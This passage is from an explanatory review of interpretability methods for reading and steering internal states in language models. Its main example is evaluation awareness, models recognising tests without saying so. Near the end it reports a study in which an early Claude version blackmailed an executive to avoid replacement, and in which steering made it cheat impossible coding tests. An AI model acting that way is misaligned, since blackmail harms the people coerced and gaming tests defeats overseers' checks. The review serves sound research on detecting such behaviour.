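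Aliasing also explains the standard probe's results in Devbunova's study, where the training examples labeled "evaluation" were exactly those in benchmark format. The remedy in both cases is to include examples on which the candidate labels disagree.

A score near 0 means that the activations separate the two groups but in the opposite order, while a score near 0.5 means that this probe found nothing at this layer and token. The information may still be elsewhere, as in the Nemotron model, or in a form that can't be recovered by a weighted sum of the activations, like the queue bit in the early layers. Showing that it is absent would require a much wider search and evidence that the same method can find information known to be present.

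Testing for a new state also means comparing versions of a model, and the result can depend on whether a researcher fits a new probe to each version or applies one fixed probe to all of them. Jayabahu compared these options on one Llama model under 14 different system prompts. On trials with rivals, newly fitted probes gave scores from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks like a large change inside the model. A single fixed probe gave scores from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from refitting the probe. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out trials with allies.

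A fixed probe can mislead in the opposite way, by missing information that is still present. When Jayabahu applied probes trained to read a stated bit to the queue task, scores fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000. Fine-tuning rotated the evaluation direction in the Olmo models, so a probe fixed on the base model might miss information that remains after fine-tuning, and a refitted one might find a different distinction. Jayabahu recommends reporting both the fixed and refitted scores before treating a difference between them as a change in the model.

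## Finding states without labels and comparing with untrained networks

A probe can only find a state that a researcher has already named and labelled. To find others, researchers use unsupervised methods, which decompose activations without labels, and name the results afterwards. These methods return results for any network, including one that has learned nothing, so researchers also need null models, which are comparison networks that should lack the state.

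### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned set. For an activation $a$, it computes a strength $f_i(a) \ge 0$ for every direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(a),$$

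a loss that Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives in nearly the same form. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions usually have length one, because otherwise the network could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

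Each direction, with its strength, is a feature. Enkhbayar's autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 32,768 of them. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the passages where it is strongest and usually have a language model write an explanation. A feature that is active mainly on test prompts would be a candidate for evaluation awareness, even if nobody had been looking for it.

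An autoencoder can also miss a state, particularly one that is rare in its training text. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. So if one autoencoder is trained on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, a feature found only by the second may be an accident of that autoencoder's training run.

### Crosscoders and features that only look new

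Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by learning one set of features for both models. Each feature has a single strength for a given input but two directions, one per model. If $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the activations of the older and newer models on the same text, the loss is

$$\lVert a^A - \hat a^A \rVert^2 + \lVert a^B - \hat a^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right).$$

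The directions no longer have length one. Their lengths, called decoder norms, show how much a feature contributes to each model, and a feature's relative decoder norm is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature. A value near 1 means only the newer model seems to have it, and researchers have treated such features as new. A feature can have a different direction in each model, so a concept whose direction fine-tuning has only rotated, as happened with the evaluation direction in the Olmo models, can still count as shared. Researchers have also extended the method to several checkpoints from one pretraining run.

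However, the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a concept has strength $s$ in one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $c$. The part of the loss that depends on $c$ is $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, if a concept has strength 2 in the newer model and 0.4 in the older one, the crosscoder reconstructs it with strengths 1.5 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is then 1, even though the older model has the concept at a fifth of the newer model's strength.

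The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. A shared feature adds $\lambda f(\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert)$ to the loss, and two separate features with the same strength and directions, one for each model, add the same total. If the concept is active in slightly different passages in the two models, separate features fit better than a shared one. The crosscoder may then make it look as if one feature disappeared and another appeared, even though both models had the concept.

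Minder, Dumas and colleagues described both artefacts in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) and found that they were common in a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To detect them, the researchers fit the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best explains each model's activations. If the feature is new, the multiple for the older model should be about zero. In the example above, it would be about a fifth of the multiple for the newer model. To prevent the artefacts, they replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of inputs. This removes the pressure to shrink weak contributions, and it discourages duplicates because they use up two places where one would do. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic propose instead to reserve some features for concepts that both models share and penalise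 those features less.

### Turning activations into sentences

A list of features still needs interpreting, but a method Anthropic published in May 2026 produces readable text directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation $a$ in place of a token and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only $z$ and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of $a$. Training minimises the average of $\lVert a - R(z) \rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to good reconstructions.

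Nothing in this objective requires the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - R(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2},$$

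which is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar a$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The prompt for the summaries asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. A description that reads like a report of thoughts may owe some of that style to the prompt.

The researchers checked the descriptions in several ways. The descriptions became better during training at revealing facts that the activations should contain, though the gains were sometimes small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% accuracy on one classification task. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, which is evidence that they don't contain a hidden code. The researchers also edited descriptions and used the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to steer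 the model. In one case, the system prompt set a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector of the same kind worked less well.

Specific claims in the descriptions were often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens. These checks covered only claims about the input text, because nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about what a model believes.

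For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions changed when awareness should change. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response from Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as showing awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of responses showing awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. More realistic prompts lowered the share or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved it in the expected direction.

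These rates are rough. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because it is applied to 50 tokens in each response. Two sessions out of 50 are also compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The comparisons between conditions are stronger evidence, but the realistic rewrites also changed the format of the prompts, the same confound Devbunova found in ordinary probes. The researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, so the verbalizer's output may partly reflect the vectors themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

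Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticize the training objective. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too. Anthropic's results partly support this. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor produce an activation close to the original.

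A verbalizer may also guess from the text, since an activation contains much information about the words the model has just read, and the verbalizer is itself a language model capable of drawing inferences from them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the conversation transcript alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks for such methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tasks too. The method is most informative about things the transcript does not contain, such as a secret acquired in fine-tuning.

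*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to 12 fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed a verbalizer the difference between the activations of such a model and those of its original, and recovered the word for most models. Verbalizing this difference is a direct way to look for what fine-tuning has added. But a good guesser might find some of the words from the hints in the transcript alone. Anthropic has run harder tests on deliberately altered models.

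Researchers also disagree about whether more training makes the descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes training the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness, and unsupported details increased more slowly.

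### The Jacobian lens and the "global workspace"

In July 2026 Anthropic published another unsupervised method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). According to global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store that many separate processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something that works similarly, but they take no position on whether it involves subjective experience.

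Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make a model write. A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ shifts the final-layer activations at that token and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of each shift per unit of change. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial a_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial a_{\ell,t}} \right].$$

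Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could say in many contexts, rather than what it is about to say in this one. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out $3^2 - 2$, "nine" appeared in the later layers and "seven" in layers after that.

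The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The limit matters because there are more tokens than entries in an activation, so without it the directions might be able to produce any activation. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

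To check whether this small part matters for reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". Over many such trials, swaps along lens directions put the new item among the model's top five answers 88% of the time. The researchers then split concept vectors computed without the lens into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same magnitude.

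In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that a tracker of consciousness based on what a model can verbalise is unfalsifiable, and that none of the paper's controls addresses this. This is a good objection to the naming experiments. The researchers chose the directions for their average effect on output, so we would expect them to affect answers, as Gurnee and colleagues partly concede. The citrus and arithmetic results are less circular, because the model was writing about something else at the time. Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared in the lens.

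*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the selection effect precise. If $J_\ell$ has singular values $\sigma_i$ with input directions $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$, the lens direction for a token with output vector $w$ is

$$\sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, w \rangle\, v_i .$$

Because of the factor $\sigma_i$, every lens direction leans towards changes that the later layers amplify, whatever the token. A random vector of equal length is therefore a weak control, and the lens direction of an unrelated token would be a fairer one.

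Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who work on the neuroscience of the global workspace, were largely favourable. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes several close similarities to the human global workspace. They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Anthropic's researchers while the paper was still changing, and some of the changes responded to those questions.

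Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was most persuaded by questions that require an intermediate step. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model presumably has to identify France before it can reach Paris. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that, in the middle layers, exchanging the intermediate concept changed answers more effectively than exchanging the answer. That would be odd if the direction for "France" worked only because it resembled the one for "Paris". However, in Nanda's replication on an open Qwen model, the two exchanges were about equally effective on some prompts.

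Nanda concludes that models probably have a working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens is a noisy approximation to it. The lens will miss concepts that don't correspond to single tokens and sometimes show concepts that aren't there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) identifies the averaging as one likely source of noise, because most of the Jacobian's magnitude comes from a few pairs of token positions and the rest mainly blurs the result. Nanda is less convinced by the experiments on evaluation awareness, because suppressing a direction for a word like "fake" may simply stop the model from writing that word, and what the model has written affects what it does next.

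### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

- the normal trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
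- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and their counterparts at the output left in place;
- the model as it was at the very start of training;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a stable representation.

The researchers trained autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 features per autoencoder, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain each feature. They then showed Llama passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the explanation. They used the AUROC of these judgements as the feature's interpretability score. The random networks scored close to the trained one, especially in the largest model, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the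 trained network scored noticeably higher, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers.

The random networks seem to do well because they leave so much of the input intact. A random network still turns each occurrence of "dog" into a similar activation, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog", and the explanation "the word dog" will earn an excellent score. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

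$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

Entropy cannot replace the interpretability score, because it was also consistently high in the control, whose features followed no particular word and were close to meaningless. A feature with both a good score and high entropy is a better candidate for something learned, but it could still be simple, such as a feature for punctuation marks. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. The result may also be specific to language, where most concepts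 are rare and closely tied to particular words. Autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones.

### Chance hits and a significance test

Random networks can also appear to represent emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fed 300 film-review sentences to a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, with entirely random weights. The paper averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced every layer to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive at $p < 0.05$, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 5% of the time. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

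One should expect these correlations from running many tests. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers, or 600 pairs in total. If none of them is related to sentiment, about $600 \times 0.05 = 30$ will still pass at the 0.05 level. If the tests were independent, the number would usually fall between 20 and 40. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so real counts vary more, and the false positives tend to cluster in a way that looks like a pattern. A researcher who reported only the ten strongest correlations could produce a convincing figure even if no component were related to sentiment.

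The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 600 pairs then has to reach $p < 0.00008$, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false hits among those reported. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

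$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q ,$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ the acceptable share. For 600 tests and $q = 0.1$, the tenth smallest $p$-value would have to be at most 0.0017.

Enkhbayar applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders by giving each feature a synthetic copy that matches its correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the label. A feature counts only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. With sentiment as the label and a target of at most 10% false hits, 129 of the 512 most active features in Pythia-70M passed. A feature can fail for lack of data or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation. The guarantee on false hits also depends on a Gaussian model of feature strengths, which poorly fits features that are mostly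 zero.

Correcting for multiple tests does not show that a network has *learned* anything. The random BERT's component correlations would probably not survive a correction, but the probe raises a harder problem. Random layers preserve information about words, and words such as "wonderful" and "boring" really do predict sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random ones. One runs the whole analysis on the trained network to get a score $T$, then on $B$ networks with fresh random weights to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

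$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\, b : T_b \ge T \,\}}{B + 1} .$$

If 4 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, then $\hat p = 5/101$, or just under 0.05.

With 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings, and the test measures only how much the trained layers add.

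The third experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The share of variation they explained, $R^2$, was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. It fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the gap was about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. This is overwhelming evidence that the trained layers contribute something, though only a little.

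Testing many layers separately requires more random networks. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042, so no layer could pass. Using at least 239 random networks would fix this. Another solution, which takes less compute, is to let $T$ be the score of the best layer and to pick the best layer of each random network in the same way. The comparison then accounts for the luck of choosing a layer, as Noël's scrambled directions did for evaluation awareness.

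### Which null model answers which question

| Null model | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on training at all? | Whether the embeddings alone would be enough |
| Trained embeddings with random layers, or no layers | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? | When in training they began to |
| Shuffled labels | Are the labels related to the activations beyond chance? | Whether the network learned the relationship |
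| Earlier checkpoint or base model | Is the state new since then? | Which part of the later training produced it |
| Network trained on something else | Does the state depend on this particular training? | Whether the network uses it |

Shuffling labels is the easiest of these tests to pass, because any network that preserves its input also preserves whatever in the input predicts the label. A BERT with random weights could pass it for sentiment. Shuffling can also destroy structure unrelated to the state. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) looked for physical quantities in the activations of small networks that solve equations from physics. These quantities vary smoothly over space and time, as does nearly everything such a network computes. Shuffling removes this smoothness, so every quantity tested passed by more than five standard deviations.

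Patil and colleagues instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations for comparison. In a network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes how waves steepen into shocks, a linear probe recovered the equation's diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.66. At least 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08. Shuffled labels can also be a weak comparison for language data, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style. If a researcher shuffles labels token by token, a probe that only recognises the document will score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels by whole document avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything.

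The relevant comparison for the claim that fine-tuning gave a model evaluation awareness is the base model, which in the Olmo family already separated tests from ordinary use. A comparison with an untrained network would show whether even pretraining was necessary. Several groups have used the same 400 prompts, and their wording alone is nearly enough to predict their labels, so an untrained network might do well on them too.

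## Changing a state to see whether the model uses it

A comparison with untrained networks can show that training put information into a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, experimenters change the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted by the claim about its internal state.

### Steering, ablation and patching

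Steering adds a vector to the activation $a$ at a chosen layer:

$$a' = a + \alpha\, \hat v ,$$

where $\hat v$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength pushes the activation towards the state and a negative one pushes it away. The experimenter usually applies the same push at many tokens and then examines what the model writes, though some studies ask the model whether it notices anything.

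Ablating a direction removes whatever the activation contains along it:

$$a' = a - (a^\top \hat v)\, \hat v .$$

The term in brackets is the projection that Heidari and colleagues used as a probe score. In the earlier example with two-entry activations, the direction was (1, 0), so ablation turns (2, 7) into (0, 7). But test prompts in that example scored 1 on average and ordinary prompts scored 4, so a score of 0 isn't neutral. It is further to the test side than the average test. A safer version sets the score to a typical value $m$, such as the midpoint of 2.5:

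$$a' = a - (a^\top \hat v - m)\, \hat v .$$

Patching copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt $x'$ and saves the activation at some layer and token. Then the model runs on a different prompt $x$, with the saved activation in place of its own. To copy only the part along $\hat v$, one uses

$$a' = a(x) + \big[(a(x') - a(x))^\top \hat v\big]\, \hat v .$$

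For example, $x'$ could present a task as a test, and $x$ could present the same task as ordinary use. If patching makes the model answer $x$ as it answers $x'$, the patched activation carries a difference between $x$ and $x'$ that affects the answer.

Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour. Strong steering may work through parts of the network that ordinary prompts never engage, so success does not show that the model normally relies on the direction. Ablation tests for that reliance. If a model behaves differently on tests, and the difference remains after ablation, the model did not need that direction to produce it. Steering with a negative strength is not a substitute for ablation, because it subtracts the same amount from every activation, including those that had little of the state. Patching a whole activation has the advantage of using values that the model itself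 produced. Patching from a run that has the state tests whether the state can change behaviour, while patching from a run that lacks it tests whether the model relies on the state.

### Controls for a steering experiment

Any large disturbance may change a model's output, so experimenters add random vectors of the same length for comparison. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model towards writing analogies. One quality score stayed near 3.22 with random vectors and rose to 3.94 with the analogy vector. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that invite analogies lowered a related score from 3.22 to 2.41. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added a stricter comparison, using vectors of equal length at right angles to the emotion directions. Neither these nor random vectors reproduced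 the effect of the emotion vectors, and reversing the sign of the emotion vectors reversed their effect.

Comparing with random vectors is still a weak test, because later layers may respond more strongly to any meaningful direction. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) therefore compares each concept with a similar one. Steering towards Paris must raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, steering towards Tokyo must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

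Strength needs a common unit. The same value of $\alpha$ can be a nudge in one model and a shove in another, because activations differ in size. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models at similar nominal strengths, and the measured shifts ranged from under 20 to over 7,500. The paper attributes much of this range to the geometry of the models' activations, not to stronger representations of emotion. Wu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

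$$a' = a + c\,\lVert a \rVert\, \hat v .$$

The way steering is done and measured can affect claims of emergence. With unadjusted vectors, a fixed layer and the probability of a single target token as the outcome, steering seemed to work better as Qwen models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors' length varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size. Correcting any one of the units, the outcome measure, or the choice of layer and strength removed the trend. With all the corrections in place, steering worked at every size. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase with size is still possible.

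Testing several strengths also shows where steering begins to damage the model. Wu and colleagues found that the effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then declined. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the conditions agreed that steering had shifted the emotional tone as intended. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger was mostly garbled profanity. If a model in that condition refused fewer harmful requests, this would not show that anger had made it less cautious, because it might have lost the ability to write a refusal. Measuring fluency and performance on unrelated tasks helps to detect such damage.

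Failing to steer a model is weak evidence that it lacks a state, particularly if the behaviour can't change much. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that vectors for mathematical concepts worked only in a narrow range of strengths and had little effect on content. A proof about one kind of object can't easily be made slightly more about another, in the way that most texts can be made more emotional.

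### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which researchers decoded a state and then showed that a model used it involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that probes with a hidden layer could still read the contents of each square from the model's activations.

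As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, the probe might have computed the board state itself, or the rest of the network might not have used the information the probe found. The original researchers therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board that differed in one square. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so the researchers could use the rules of Othello to make a precise prediction for each edit. The model's predicted moves shifted to fit the edited board, which would be very unlikely if the edits had only caused a general disturbance.

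Later work revised the account of how the model stores the board. The original probes had labelled squares as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) labelled them as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a single weighted sum that identifies "mine" cannot also identify "black" on every turn. A more powerful probe had seemed necessary largely because of the researchers' choice of labels. The later study also used a simpler intervention, adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer instead of running several rounds of optimisation against the probe.

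Smaller versions of the model show that a state can be equally easy to decode from two models that use it to different degrees. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) decoded the board from the first layer of a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer one. A four-layer model used the board, but editing the board in the one-layer model did not change the predicted moves to match, perhaps because the model has almost no computation left after that layer. Even so, a model with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time.

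### Editing a state or pushing towards an answer

Othello-GPT is convincing because the new board has consequences that the edit does not specify. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built the same kind of test for larger models in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit by changing the activations along at most 16 directions, and left the written text unchanged.

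If the edit changed the model's working state, the model should have applied the next move to the flipped bit. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equivalent edits along random directions. Changing the next move changed the result to match, so the edit had not just inserted an answer.

Ordinary steering did much worse on a related test. Function vectors are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads while a model performs a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. Shih and colleagues chose two settings in which these vectors worked well. As a reference, they copied in the activations from a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly, at the chosen layer and every later one. In a Qwen model, the vectors achieved 54% of the reference effect, but they were 77 times as long as the typical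 natural difference between a prompt that demonstrated the task and one that did not. In a Llama model, they achieved 82% and were 26 times as long. Vectors the size of the natural difference had little effect, and copying the real activation at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of the reference effect.

The vectors had therefore produced the right answers without recreating the state from which the model normally produces them. This is why a study should report the length of its steering vector relative to the natural difference between conditions. Shih and colleagues selected only two settings, so their result does not show how often steering works this way.

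### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports the most prominent steering results on emotion-like states. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations.

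Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the recipe in detail. There were 100 story topics and 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or 205,200 in total. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar a_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

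$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar a_{e'} .$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also took the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half the variance, and projected them out of every vector.

Several checks suggested that the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation just before the reply increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector, although only a number in the prompt had changed.

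In the main steering experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate reached 72% with more desperation and less calm, and fell to 0% with less desperation and more calm.

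Some vectors had less orderly effects. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Researchers who tested only one strength could have reported either result as the effect of anger. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail.

On programming tasks with impossible requirements, steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Steering away from "calm" had the same effect and also filled the model's text with capitalised outbursts. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

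Anthropic describes these results as evidence of "functional emotions", which it defines as patterns of expression and behaviour modelled after human emotions and driven by abstract representations of emotion concepts. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. It also doesn't imply a lasting mood, because the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of fictional characters. The vectors come from pretraining. Later training changed how strongly they activate, for example raising "gloomy" and lowering "enthusiastic", so it produced a new pattern of activation rather than new representations.

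The experiments support the claim that these directions can change behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the unsteered model blackmails *because* of desperation. Activation along "desperate" spiked as the model decided on blackmail, but that is only a correlation, and adding calm is different from removing desperation. One could test whether the blackmail depends on desperation by holding activation along "desperate" at its usual level throughout the scenario and checking whether the 22% blackmail rate falls.

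Hollowell repeated the extraction on a 27-billion-parameter base Gemma model, using new stories written by Claude. The main axis of variation again corresponded to how pleasant an emotion is, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original. Some of this structure was already present in the token embeddings, where the correlation was 0.48. Hollowell did not test steering, so the replication does not show whether these activations affect the model's behavior.

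### Emotions, situations or something narrower

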